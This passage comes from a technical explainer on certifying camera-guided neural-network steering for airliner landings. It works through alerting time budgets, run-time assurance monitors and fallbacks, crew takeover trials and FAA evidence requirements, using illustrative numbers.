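Once a manufacturer knows how long pilots take to respond, it can work backwards to the longest alerting delay that still lets them recover. Rearranging the earlier inequality gives

longest annunciation time = available time − pilot response time − aircraft recovery time

Every term needs a cautious value: the shortest available time, a response time that covers nearly all pilots, and a recovery time for the worst runway surface the aircraft may land on. If the result is negative, some pilots will be too late even if the alert starts the instant the failure occurs.

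### A time budget for the landing roll

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An autopilot steers an airliner by camera guidance at 60 metres a second (117 knots) along the centre of a runway 45 metres wide. The outer wheels are 5 metres from the middle of the aircraft, which leaves 17.5 metres between them and the runway edge. The network then misjudges the aircraft's heading, and the autopilot turns the nose away from the centre line by the same angle. Leaving out the time that the turn takes,

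available time = 17.5 / (60 × sin(heading error))

A 1-degree error makes the aircraft drift sideways at about 1 metre a second, so it reaches the edge after 16.7 seconds. A 3-degree error leaves only 5.6 seconds. The pilot needs 6.8 seconds to respond, which is the 95th percentile from the earlier log-normal example, and the aircraft needs 1 second to stop drifting. The limits are therefore

1-degree error: 16.7 − 6.8 − 1 = 8.9 seconds

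3-degree error: 5.6 − 6.8 − 1 = −2.2 seconds

An alert within 8.9 seconds is enough for the smaller error, but no alert is fast enough for the larger one. The table shows how the time limit depends on the share of pilots the manufacturer wants to cover.

| Heading error | Available time | Limit covering 50% of pilots | Limit covering 95% | Limit covering 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1° | 16.7 s | 12.7 s | 8.9 s | 6.1 s |
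| 2° | 8.4 s | 4.4 s | 0.6 s | none |
| 3° | 5.6 s | 1.6 s | none | none |

A manufacturer that used the median response time would wrongly conclude that a limit of 1.6 seconds makes a 3-degree error safe. A system could meet that limit on every test and half of the pilots would still leave the runway, because they take longer than the median to respond.

The requirement drafted earlier for the runway alignment system allows 2 seconds for the warning, counted from when the heading error reaches 2 degrees. The budget in the table allows only 0.6 seconds from that point, so the warning alone would come too late for some pilots. The requirement can still work because it also requires the autopilot to hold the runway heading until a pilot takes over.

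Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. An aircraft braking at 2 metres per second squared stops after 900 metres, and with a 1-degree error it would drift only 15.7 metres and stay on the runway. But braking adds only 0.6 seconds with a 3-degree error.

Other assumptions are optimistic. If the aircraft starts 5 metres closer to the edge, the limit for a 1-degree error falls from 8.9 to 4.1 seconds. Allowing only one second for recovery is also optimistic. To stop the sideways drift from a 3-degree error in that time, the tyres would have to push the aircraft sideways with a force of about a third of its weight, and a wet runway may not provide enough grip.

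Covering 95% of pilots may not be enough either. In the earlier reliability example, only one dangerous output in 10,000 could go uncorrected. On the same response-time curve, covering all but one pilot in 10,000 takes about 19 seconds. That is more than the 16.7 seconds available for a 1-degree error, so no alert would be fast enough for that error either. Nobody has tested enough pilots to know whether the curve is accurate for responses this rare, and some late responses would do no more than put the wheels in the grass. The FAA lets specialists judge whether the crew will respond in time, so a manufacturer may never have to do this calculation. The manufacturer should still do it, because it shows how much the safety case would depend on that judgement.

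### Converting cycles to seconds

The ten-cycle count in the requirement by Paul and colleagues has to fit into the same budget, at whatever rate the system runs.

| Cycles per second | Time for ten cycles | Distance along the runway | Sideways drift, 1° error | Sideways drift, 3° error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 s | 20 m | 0.3 m | 1 m |
| 10 | 1 s | 60 m | 1 m | 3.1 m |
| 1 | 10 s | 600 m | 10.5 m | Off the runway after 5.6 s |

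At ten cycles a second, the count takes a ninth of the 8.9 seconds. At one cycle a second, it exceeds the whole limit.

Even the faster system can miss the limit. With the earlier monitor, which flags a failure in only 80% of cycles, about 9% of failures would take longer than 8.9 seconds to announce.

It is better to set the limit in seconds first and derive the number of confirmation cycles from it. Suppose the limit is 8.9 seconds, a slow drift takes 6 seconds to exceed the monitor's tolerance, and the display needs 0.5 seconds. That leaves 2.4 seconds for confirmation, or 24 cycles at ten cycles a second.

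### Giving the pilot more time

When the budget is negative, the designer can try to lengthen the available time or shorten the pilot's response. One way is to warn the crew before the system leaves its operating limits. On the approach described earlier, an aircraft at a height of 300 metres is about 79 seconds from the ground. If visibility is getting worse, or the protection level is approaching the alert limit, a warning at that height gives the crew time to climb away. The warning threshold has to be well inside the operating limit, so the crew will abandon some landings that would have gone well. An early warning also depends on a trend that the aircraft can measure, so it would not help when a network suddenly misreads a clear image.

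Designers can also restrict the function to slower phases. With a 3-degree error, a two-second alerting limit becomes workable below about 34 metres a second (66 knots). An aircraft that touches down at 60 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared takes 13 seconds and about 600 metres to slow to that speed. Something else would have to steer until then, and an airline that wants the system for landing in fog might see little point in buying it.

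The pilot could also keep hands and feet on the controls to respond faster. A two-second limit would work for a 3-degree error only if 95% of pilots responded within 2.6 seconds. If response times kept the same relative spread, the median pilot would have to respond in about 1.1 seconds instead of 3. Some drivers braked for a red stop sign in less than a second, so this may be possible for a simple, expected action. But the pilot would still have to realise that the guidance is wrong. A manufacturer would need its own tests before it used 1.1 seconds in a safety case.

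### Limiting what the network can command

The 3-degree case is impossible only because the autopilot follows the network to an error that large. If a separate component kept the aircraft within 1 degree of the runway heading, as measured by the inertial system, the worst error would fall from 3 degrees to 1 and the limit would become 8.9 seconds. The cap would also slow legitimate corrections, so an aircraft 5 metres from the centre line would need almost 5 seconds to get back.

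A more flexible design allows large corrections in the middle of the runway and only small ones near the edge. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, describe a filter of this kind for a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies one aircraft into formation with another. The filter receives the network's command and passes on the closest command that keeps the aircraft safe:

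choose u to minimise ‖u(network) − u‖², subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

Here u is the command that reaches the controls and h is the safety margin, which for a landing aircraft could be the distance to the runway edge. The function α is zero when there is no margin left and rises as the margin grows. For example, if α(h) is 0.1 × h, an aircraft 17.5 metres from the edge may approach it at up to 1.75 metres a second, which corresponds to a heading error of 1.7 degrees. At 5 metres, the limit falls to 0.5 metres a second. A safe command from the network passes through unchanged.

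Distance alone is too simple a measure of the margin. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum permitted separation but closing too fast to avoid a collision. For the runway, h would also have to account for how fast the aircraft is drifting and how quickly it can turn.

The filter also needs a source of position that doesn't depend on the network, so that it can locate the edge of the runway. This source can be accurate enough for the filter even if it isn't accurate enough to replace the network. For example, a satellite position that is good to 3 metres may be too rough for smooth steering, but the filter can subtract those 3 metres from the margin and still keep the wheels on the runway.

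### Switching to a simpler controller

With automatic switching, the pilot's response no longer has to fit within the time limit. For the 3-degree error, subtracting only the 1-second recovery from 5.6 seconds leaves 4.6 seconds to detect the failure and switch.

The general method is run-time assurance, in which a trustworthy monitor checks a function that nobody can fully verify and replaces it when it behaves incorrectly. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes this as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers, until engineers can prove enough about the neural networks themselves.

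The main standard is ASTM International's F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It divides the system into an input manager that checks the data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more fallbacks, which it calls recovery functions. The designer sets two boundaries. Crossing the inner one triggers the switch, and crossing the outer one means that the system has failed. The fallback has to act in the space between them. On the runway, the outer boundary could be the edge and the inner one a predicted position several metres short of it.

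ASTM does not set a number of seconds. It requires the designer to quantify every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, including the time to recognise the problem, choose a fallback, start it and switch to it. These delays are a useful checklist for the 4.6 seconds. For example, if the heading hold takes a second to start because it was switched off to save computing power, that second counts towards the 4.6.

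The standard also limits where the network may operate. If D(M) is the set of conditions in which at least one monitor works, and D(R) the set in which at least one fallback works, then the protected conditions are

D = D(M) ∩ D(R)

If the monitor needs satellite navigation and the heading hold works only in light crosswinds, the network may steer only when the aircraft has a satellite position and the crosswind is light. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues on the standard's revision, explains that designers must add a monitor or fallback for any conditions the existing ones don't cover, or prohibit operation in those conditions. It also says that the protective components need the same assurance level as the function they protect. A level A steering function would therefore need a level A monitor, switch and fallback, even though the network could remain unassured.

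ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft, but says that it may suit some crewed ones and that a human may serve as the fallback. Allowing a human fallback is hard to reconcile with the standard's requirement that the fallback's output be available at the moment the monitor selects it. A heading hold that is already running can meet this requirement, but a pilot who needs 6.8 seconds can meet it only if the monitor selects the pilot that far in advance.

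### A demonstration on a taxiway

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace. A neural network estimated the position of the runway or taxiway centre line from camera images, and a controller used the estimate to steer. Conventional software separately estimated how far the aircraft had strayed.

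By default, the monitor made its estimate by adding up the aircraft's movements from satellite navigation. If satellite navigation was unavailable or less accurate, the monitor used a conventional program that looks for the painted line in camera images. If both failed, it added up accelerations from the inertial system, starting from the last good position. The order affects the time budget because an inertial estimate gets worse the longer it runs.

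The monitor could have the aircraft continue normally, slow down or halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and allows time for the network's estimate to improve and the monitor's confidence to rise, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops. Another monitor checked whether the current image resembled the training data, which helped determine when to resume after slowing or halting.

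The engineers trained the network badly to provoke errors. In one run, a network trained only on morning images steered at four in the afternoon, and in another, a network trained on afternoon images steered at noon. The monitors intervened and maintained safety in both runs. These are convincing examples of the mechanism, but Cofer gives no rate of missed or false interventions.

The same approach would not work in the landing example. At an illustrative taxiing speed of 10 metres a second, an aircraft braking at 2 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres and, with a heading error of 3 degrees, drifts only 1.3 metres sideways. From 60 metres a second, it would need 900 metres to stop and would drift 47 metres, far beyond the runway edge. "Halt" is a good fallback for taxiing, but a landing aircraft needs a fallback that can steer while the aircraft slows down.

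Cofer also asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. They can on a taxiway with a painted line and a satellite signal. In fog, the conventional vision program may fail along with the network, and the aircraft then depends on the satellite signal and the inertial system.

### Redundant channels and safety nets

If one of three cameras fails, the system can continue on the other two after a delay of a few cycles. This is often the smoothest fallback because the steering does not have to change. It protects much better against a broken camera than against a misleading scene, which can cause errors in all three networks at once. If the two remaining channels disagree after the first failure, the computer can detect that at least one is wrong but cannot tell which, so the system still needs another way to steer.

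A different solution is to remove the network's errors before the aircraft flies. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for collision avoidance. Developers can calculate the best manoeuvre for every point on a grid of inputs, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft. The full table can take up hundreds of gigabytes, but the latest variants of one current flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can learn the table and store it in much less space, but it gets some entries wrong.

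A safety net is a small table of the correct answers for the entries that the network gets wrong. To build it, the developers run the network on every grid point and compare its answers with the full table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if the input is not there. In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97% of the data. The combined systems were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

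These systems give the correct answer at every grid point, so a monitor has no network errors to detect there. Christensen and colleagues point out that checking single points does not prove that the values between them are correct, whereas an earlier version of the method checked continuous regions. The crew would still need an alert if a sensor failed, because even a correct table gives the wrong advice when it receives the wrong distance.

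Safety nets cannot do the same for a runway camera, because they need a table with the correct answer for every possible image. Nobody has such a table, and it would be too large to build. Even the tiny images in the runway alignment system have 128 grey values, and if each has 256 possible levels, there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible images. The method suits networks that compress a known answer table, so a network that interprets camera images still needs a monitor and a fallback in flight.

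### What the crew must be told after an automatic switch

None of ASTM's numbered requirements requires the system to alert the crew when it switches. The standard is for uncrewed aircraft, so a manufacturer that applies it to an airliner has to add the alert. The alert is especially important because the standard also requires the switch to be free of adverse jolts. A smooth switch is safer for the aircraft, but it removes a physical cue that the pilot might have noticed.

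Hobbs and colleagues offer a better starting point. They used a hazard analysis to work out what would happen if each command or signal were missing, wrong, too early, too late, too short or too long. Their flight test has a safety pilot on board, and the analysis specifies what that pilot can see. The right-hand column below adapts the analysis to a failure of runway guidance.

| What the safety pilot learns in the flight test | What an airline crew would need on the runway |
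|---|---|
| Whether the filter is active, intervening, off, faulty or missing data | Whether the backup steering is ready, in use or unavailable |
| Whether the pilot or the automation is controlling the aircraft | Whether the network, the heading hold or a pilot is steering |
| The network's status, plan and faults | That camera guidance has failed; the details can wait until the aircraft stops |
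| Which risks the filter does not cover | That the heading hold does not correct sideways drift |

The last row is easy to forget. A crew that reads "RUNWAY HEADING" may assume that the aircraft will stay on the runway, but it will only keep pointing in the right direction, and a crosswind can still push it towards the edge.

An automatic switch therefore creates a second time limit, for alerting the pilot. Suppose the network causes a 3-degree error and the heading hold takes over after 2 seconds. The aircraft has drifted 6.3 metres by then, and it drifts up to another 3.1 metres while it straightens, which leaves about 8 metres. If the heading hold then lets the aircraft drift as if it were half a degree off, it reaches the edge 15.4 seconds later. Subtracting 6.8 seconds for the pilot and 1 second for recovery leaves 7.6 seconds for the alert, counted from when the aircraft is straight.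 A requirement for this design needs a 2-second limit for the switch and a longer limit for the alert.

The alert should still come as soon as the monitor has confirmed the failure, because a pilot who doesn't know why the aircraft is turning may steer against the correction. But the aircraft now stays on the runway even if the pilot needs two extra seconds to understand the alert.

The crew also need to know if the system might return control to the network. ASTM allows this when the network's behaviour becomes acceptable again, but advises designers to prevent frequent switching. During a landing roll of about half a minute, it is simpler to keep the fallback in control until the aircraft stops.

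If the fallback is unavailable before landing, the crew should learn this during the approach, while they still have time to climb away or choose another kind of approach. A landing that depends on the missing fallback has a negative time budget again, even if the network is working perfectly and no failure alert appears.

The hardest case is a fallback that fails while it is in use. In the flight test, the system tells the safety pilot if the filter has failed and automatically gives that pilot control. Hobbs and colleagues could reasonably trust this arrangement because the test aircraft stays well inside its normal limits to leave room for a recovery, it flies only by day in good weather, and the safety pilot does little except watch for trouble. An airline crew landing in fog would have none of these advantages. If the system automatically handed them control, nobody would be steering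 the aircraft for several seconds.

### Whether a pilot must be the final fallback

Pilot associations, including the Air Line Pilots Association in North America and the European Cockpit Association, have campaigned against reducing the number of pilots in airliner cockpits. One of their arguments also applies to the first seconds after a guidance failure. Designers cannot foresee every failure, and a pilot can sometimes solve a problem that no procedure or software covers. The crew on the Lion Air 737 MAX's second-to-last flight had no information about MCAS, but they worked out that switching off the electric trim would stop it.

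Many engineers who build advanced automation also keep a pilot as a backup. Nagarajan and colleagues describe the human safety pilot as the usual catch-all fallback in flight tests of autonomous aircraft. They also present an autopilot design by an FAA software specialist, in which a neural network or similar system continues to learn in flight. The design's first layer of protection is run-time assurance, and its second is the pilot, who can take over by disconnecting the autopilot or moving the controls.

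A cockpit warning is useless to an unconscious pilot, however quickly it sounds. One of ASTM's examples, the automatic ground collision avoidance system on US Air Force F-16s, reverses the usual roles, so that the pilot is the function that nobody can fully assure and an autopilot is the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes why a fighter might need this fallback. An F-16 student lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds.

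The F-16 system takes control only after a human pilot would have pulled up, and gives it back once the aircraft is clear of the ground. This reduces unwanted interventions and has made the system an example of successful cooperation between pilots and automation. However, it contains no neural network and compares the aircraft's path with terrain on a map, so its success is weaker evidence that the same approach would work for a system that has to recognise a runway in fog.

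Some designers want to let the pilot choose the response when there is time. In NASA flight tests described by Ancel et al. (2024), one function assesses risks such as loss of navigation or getting too close to an obstacle. Another ranks possible responses, which can then be started automatically or by a pilot. For a camera-guided approach, a system could recommend a go-around at 300 metres and start one automatically if the crew had not acted by a set height.

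With a 3-degree heading error at 60 metres a second, about one pilot in five would respond too late even if the alert started as soon as the failure occurred. If the alert started two seconds after the failure, about three in five would respond too late, so a safety case cannot rely on pilots to make the first correction. A second pilot would help little if the same confusing alert slowed them both.

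The case for keeping a pilot is stronger for errors that the monitor misses. An automatic fallback starts only when something triggers it, and the published monitors for runway images missed about half of the errors in testing. If the aircraft drifts slowly and the runway is visible, a pilot may notice the error. To remove the pilot, a manufacturer would have to show that another system can catch the errors the monitor misses, as well as steer safely after the ones it detects.

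## Testing the time limit and the takeover

A manufacturer must show that its system alerts the crew within the time limit and, separately, that crews recover the aircraft after the alert. If one test covers both, a pilot's quick response can hide a late alert. The time budget for the landing roll allowed 8.9 seconds for the alert when the heading error was 1 degree. Suppose the alert takes 12 seconds and a test pilot responds in 2. The aircraft stays on the runway and the test appears to succeed, but a pilot who needed 4 seconds would have run off the runway.

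### Measuring the time to the alert

Engineers can test the alert by fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose and recording how the system reacts. These tests don't need a pilot, so a computer can run thousands of simulated landings. The table applies the method to the runway alignment requirement drafted earlier, which counts an error above 3 metres or 2 degrees as a failure.

| Failure | How engineers can cause it | When timing starts |
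|---|---|---|
| No output | Cut the power to the cameras or crash the processors | When the flight management system has no valid position or heading |
| Frozen output | Keep sending the last good image | When the aircraft has moved far enough for the error to pass the limit |
| One wrong channel | Smear one camera lens | When the value the autopilot is using passes the limit, which may never happen if the other two channels outvote it |
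| Same error in all channels | Shift all three positions by 5 metres | Immediately |
| Slow drift | Thicken the fog gradually | When the error passes the limit |
| Intermittent error | Alternate good and bad images | At the first bad output, adding up all the bad periods |

The easiest way to inject an error is to change the network's output, as Valentin and colleagues did for the far end of the runway. But the network's uncertainty estimates still come from an image it read correctly. In a real misreading, they could be larger or smaller, which would change how quickly the monitor reacts. Engineers therefore also need to find images that the network misreads and use them in the timing tests.

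Timing should stop when the warning appears or sounds in the cockpit, as recorded by a camera and a microphone. A software log may record only when the computer requested the warning, and so omit any delay in the display or any wait for another alert to finish.

The start is harder to determine when performance degrades gradually. Suppose thickening fog makes the position error grow by half a metre a second. The error passes 3 metres after 6 seconds, the monitor declares a failure at 5 metres, and the warning starts half a second later.

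| Timing starts when | Measured time |
|---|---|
| The fog begins to thicken | 10.5 seconds |
| The error passes 3 metres | 4.5 seconds |
| The monitor declares a failure | 0.5 seconds |

The 2-second limit applies to the full 4.5 seconds, so this system fails the requirement. A manufacturer that started timing when the monitor declared a failure would report half a second and pass.

Real errors also vary from image to image. The error might be 2.8 metres, then 3.3, then 2.9, and engineers could disagree about whether the failure has begun. The requirement therefore counts the total time spent above the limit within any 10-second period. Testers should also check how much the result depends on the threshold, because at this rate of drift, moving it by half a metre changes the measured time by one second. A simulator provides the aircraft's true position, but tests on a real runway need a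 separate position reference that is much more accurate than 3 metres.

A failure that the monitor never detects has no annunciation time, so it can easily be left out of the results. Suppose the limit is 2 seconds and engineers inject 100 failures. The system announces 90 of them within the limit, after an average of 1 second, and four too late, after an average of 4 seconds. It never announces the other six. The average for the announced failures is 1.1 seconds, yet the system breached the limit in ten cases. For each kind of failure, the test report should give the longest annunciation time, the number of late alerts and the number of failures never detected. Engineers should also run landings with no failure, using the same monitor settings, and count the nuisance alerts.

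The requirement allows no more than 1 failure in 10,000 to pass without a timely warning. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 injected failures with no late or missing warnings. At half a minute each, that is 250 hours of simulation, which is practical. However, the result applies only to the mix of failures in the test, and the runs have to be independent, so 30,000 images from a few foggy approaches would not be enough.

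Pai shows how much a sign detector's reliability depends on whether its misses are independent. His no-entry sign detector examines 12 images and confirms a sign if it appears in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign in no more than one taxi operation in 5,000. If the network misses the sign in 10% of images and the misses are independent, the system fails to confirm it about once in 20,000 operations, well within the target. But if the misses all occur together, as when snow covers the sign, the system fails 10% of the time, which is 500 times the target. Pai calculates that measuring the network's error rate to within 1.2 percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, would take at least 26,393 independent samples.

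No regulator has settled how much of this testing is enough. Agogino and colleagues list the kinds of evidence the developer of a learned component should produce, but they do not say how much each level of criticality requires.

### Testing crews with a failure they do not expect

The human trial needs pilots like those who will fly the aircraft. After the 737 MAX accidents, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), a trade body, reviewed the recommendations from the investigations and listed pilot response time and representative pilots among the twelve main topics (GAMA, 2023). GAMA's follow-up paper, *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), points out that regulators already expect representative pilots but offer no detailed criteria for choosing them.

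Manufacturers' development test pilots have usually attended a test pilot school and flown many types of aircraft. They are good at finding faults in a design, but they may respond much faster than airline pilots. GAMA considers airline and other operational pilots the closest match to the eventual users, and suggests recruiting them from several customers so that they differ in language, experience and body size. It also wants them involved during development, when the design can still be changed if the results are bad. It admits that recruiting them is expensive and hard to organise.

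A trial could have each crew fly a series of routine landings in a simulator, with radio calls, checklists, changing weather and a few small problems unrelated to the cameras. The runway guidance would fail on one landing, and the crew would not be told beforehand. Crews should have completed the training that airlines will give, preferably weeks earlier, because a pilot who practised the failure that morning will be looking out for it.

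Only a pilot's first exposure counts as a surprise. After one failure, the pilot knows what the study is about and what the warning sounds like, and the experiments on surprise and on repeated takeovers suggest that later responses will be better. If 20 pilots each face ten failures, only 20 of the 200 takeovers are surprises. The later runs are still useful for purposes such as comparing two wordings of the warning, but they shouldn't go into the estimate of how often crews will fail in service. Two pilots in the same cockpit also count as one result, since each can prompt the other.

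Even the first failure a pilot sees in a simulator is less surprising than a real one, because people who volunteer for an experiment expect something to happen. The researchers can ask the pilots afterwards how surprised they were and, if the ratings are low, repeat the trial with the failure better disguised. They can't reproduce two years of faultless landings, so the results will probably be somewhat optimistic.

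Some crews in the trial should face a slow drift instead of a sudden failure. In a document on autopilots, the FAA recorded the NTSB's concern that some failures tilt the aircraft too slowly for the crew to feel, so they may not notice until it is far from its proper attitude. A trial with only abrupt failures would give pilots a physical cue they may not have in service.

Response time alone can't show whether a takeover succeeded. The copilot of Air France 447 took the controls within seconds and then stalled the aircraft. A trial should record at least four measures.

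| Measure | How to record it | A failure it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Eye tracking, cockpit speech and an interview afterwards | The pilot never hears the warning |
| Correct diagnosis | What the pilot says and which controls the pilot uses | The pilot blames a crosswind and leaves the autopilot on |
| Time | From the start of the warning to the first correct control action | The pilot steers correctly but too late |
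| Quality of control | Greatest distance from the centre line, and how often the pilot reverses the rudder | The pilot reacts in one second, overcorrects and leaves the other side of the runway |

The interview has to wait until the aircraft stops, because asking pilots for a diagnosis during the landing roll would prompt them to think about one. The researchers should also define a failed takeover before the trial, for example as a wheel leaving the runway or the aircraft coming within 3 metres of the edge. A pilot who never responds has no response time but must still count as a failure.

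### How many pilots a trial needs

Suppose 20 pilots take part and all of them recover the aircraft. The true failure rate could still be far from zero. If each pilot has a probability p of failing, the chance that all n pilots succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 pilots, p is 13.9%. If the true failure rate were one takeover in seven, a trial of 20 pilots would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures. The last column of the table gives the equivalent result when one pilot fails.

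| Pilots in the trial | Failure rate is below this if none fail | Failure rate is below this if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 59 | 5% | 8% |
| 299 | 1% | 1.6% |

Many of the experiments described earler had between 20 and 30 participants. That is enough to find a serious flaw in a warning, since a problem that affects a quarter of pilots would almost certainly appear, but too few to support a claim that 99% of takeovers succeed. The 299 results needed for that claim would take 598 pilots if each result requires a two-pilot crew.

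After one failure among 59 pilots, a manufacturer can legitimately improve the warning and run the trial again with new pilots, provided the change is real and it reports both trials. It is not legitimate to repeat an unchanged trial until nobody fails, because a system with a 5% failure rate will pass a 20-pilot trial more than a third of the time.

Airline service can eventually provide the missing data. For example, if the network failed once per 10,000 flight hours, 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would have 30 failures a year. That would give 59 takeovers in about two years, most of them the pilot's first. The FAA allows manufacturers of novel systems to start with cautious assumptions and relax them later based on service data. An airline could, for instance, start by using the guidance only when pilots can see the runway. Without such a restriction, passengers would be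 on board for the takeovers that the simulator trial was too small to assess.

### How much risk the crew can remove

The results of both demonstrations can go into one calculation. All of the inputs here are illustrative. The network fails once per 10,000 flight hours, the monitor detects 99% of the failures in time, and 5% of takeovers fail. If every failed takeover and every undetected failure leads to the same accident, the rates are

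failed takeovers: 10⁻⁴ × 0.99 × 0.05 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

undetected failures: 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The total probability of an accident is about 6 in a million per hour. Together, the monitor and the crew make an accident about 17 times less likely than a network failure. Whether that is enough depends on how severe the accident would be.

| Failure condition | FAA target per flight hour | The example's 6 in a million |
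|---|---|---|
| Major | 10 in a million or less | Meets the target |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million or less | About 60 times too high |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion or less | About 6,000 times too high |

The FAA treats these targets as aids to judgement. A result up to twice the major target, or three times either of the others, may still count as "on the order of" the required value. The manufacturer must also show that no single failure, however rare, can cause a catastrophic condition.

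To support the 5% in the example, the manufacturer would need a trial of 59 pilots with no failures. If it tested 20 pilots and all succeeded, it could claim no better than 14%. The total would then rise to about 15 in a million, which is over the major target but within the FAA's factor of two.

Better pilots can't make up for a weak monitor, because even if every takeover succeeded, the undetected failures alone would be ten times the hazardous target. Dario and colleagues tested three monitors, which missed half of the network's errors. At that rate, undetected failures alone would come to 50 in a million, which exceeds the major target too. The hazardous target could be met, for example, if the monitor detected 99.95% of failures and only one takeover in 2,000 failed. Demonstrating that takeover success rate would take about 6,000 pilots without a failure.

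The example also spreads the risk over the whole flight, which the FAA does not allow for a function used in only one phase. If flights last four hours and the network is used only during landing, one failure per 10,000 flight hours means one failure in every 2,500 landings. The FAA would apply the target to each flight, so the total becomes 24 in a million and misses even the target for major failures. The manufacturer can't bring the total back down by arguing that thick fog is rare, because the analysis should usually assume a Category III landing if the aircraft is approved for them.

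An official safety analysis would probably not include the 5%, because the FAA relies on specialists' judgement of the crew's response instead. In this example, assuming that every takeover succeeds would remove five-sixths of the estimated risk. The FAA warns, however, that crew action should not replace proper system design. A 5% estimate from a simulator is too rough to prove compliance, but a reviewer can use the calculation to see how much of the safety case depends on the crew.

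### What regulators accept as evidence

Under the American rule on equipment that pilots use, 14 CFR 25.1302 (eCFR, *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*), the manufacturer must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform all the tasks associated with it, both by itself and in combination with other systems. The rule also requires the equipment to help crews manage their errors, but this part excludes errors of skill in flying by hand. A manufacturer might therefore argue that this part doesn't cover a pilot who notices the warning and then oversteers, but it would still have to show that crews can perform the task safely.

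The FAA's guidance on the rule, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), describes five kinds of evidence. The table applies them to the runway guidance warning.

| Evidence | What it could show | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of similarity | The warning has the same tone and colours as one already approved | Features approved on separate aircraft may conflict in one cockpit |
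| Design description | The warning follows the aircraft's existing alerting philosophy | Rarely enough alone |
| Calculation or analysis | Both pilots can see the text from their seats | The manufacturer may have to justify applying published data to its own aircraft |
| Evaluation | Crews understand the warning in a simulator | The equipment need not match the final design, and FAA officials are usually absent |
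| Test | Crews respond properly to the final equipment, with an FAA official present | Flight tests can include only conditions that are safe to produce |

The FAA expects more rigorous evidence when a design is novel, complex or closely connected to other systems. A network that steers an airliner in fog is all three, so a statement of similarity should not be enough for it, even if the warning itself looks familiar. Making an airliner veer towards the runway edge in real fog would be too dangerous, so the main evidence has to come from a simulator. The FAA requires high realism only in the parts of the simulation that matter for the question being tested. For this warning, those would include the view through fog, the feel of the rudder pedals and the other alerts.

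The guidance leaves the number of pilots and the required success rate to be agreed for each project. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, a review for the FAA, caution that a response time measured in one situation does not easily transfer to another. They say more research is needed on checking the response times and error rates that manufacturers assume. They interviewed ten FAA staff about the boards that assess pilot training for new aircraft, and found that the boards' practice varied with the person in charge. They suggest recording past decisions and the reasons for them. If reviews of takeover trials vary as much, reviewers may disagree about whether the same trial is adequate.

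A reviewer should be suspicious if a demonstration has any of these features:

- The manufacturer gives only an average alert time, or leaves out failures that produced no alert.
- Timing starts when the monitor declares a failure, or the test report doesn't define the start for a slow drift.
- The engineers used the same images to set the monitor's thresholds and to test it.
- The developer retrained the network after the timing tests. Retraining can change which images the network misreads, so the old results may no longer apply.
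- All the pilots work for the manufacturer, or knew that the guidance would fail.
- The number of takeovers is much larger than the number of crews.
- The warning was the only alert in the cockpit, although the fault behind it would have caused several.
- The manufacturer excluded slow or confused pilots as unrepresentative after seeing their results.
- The safety analysis assumes a success rate that the trial was too small to show.
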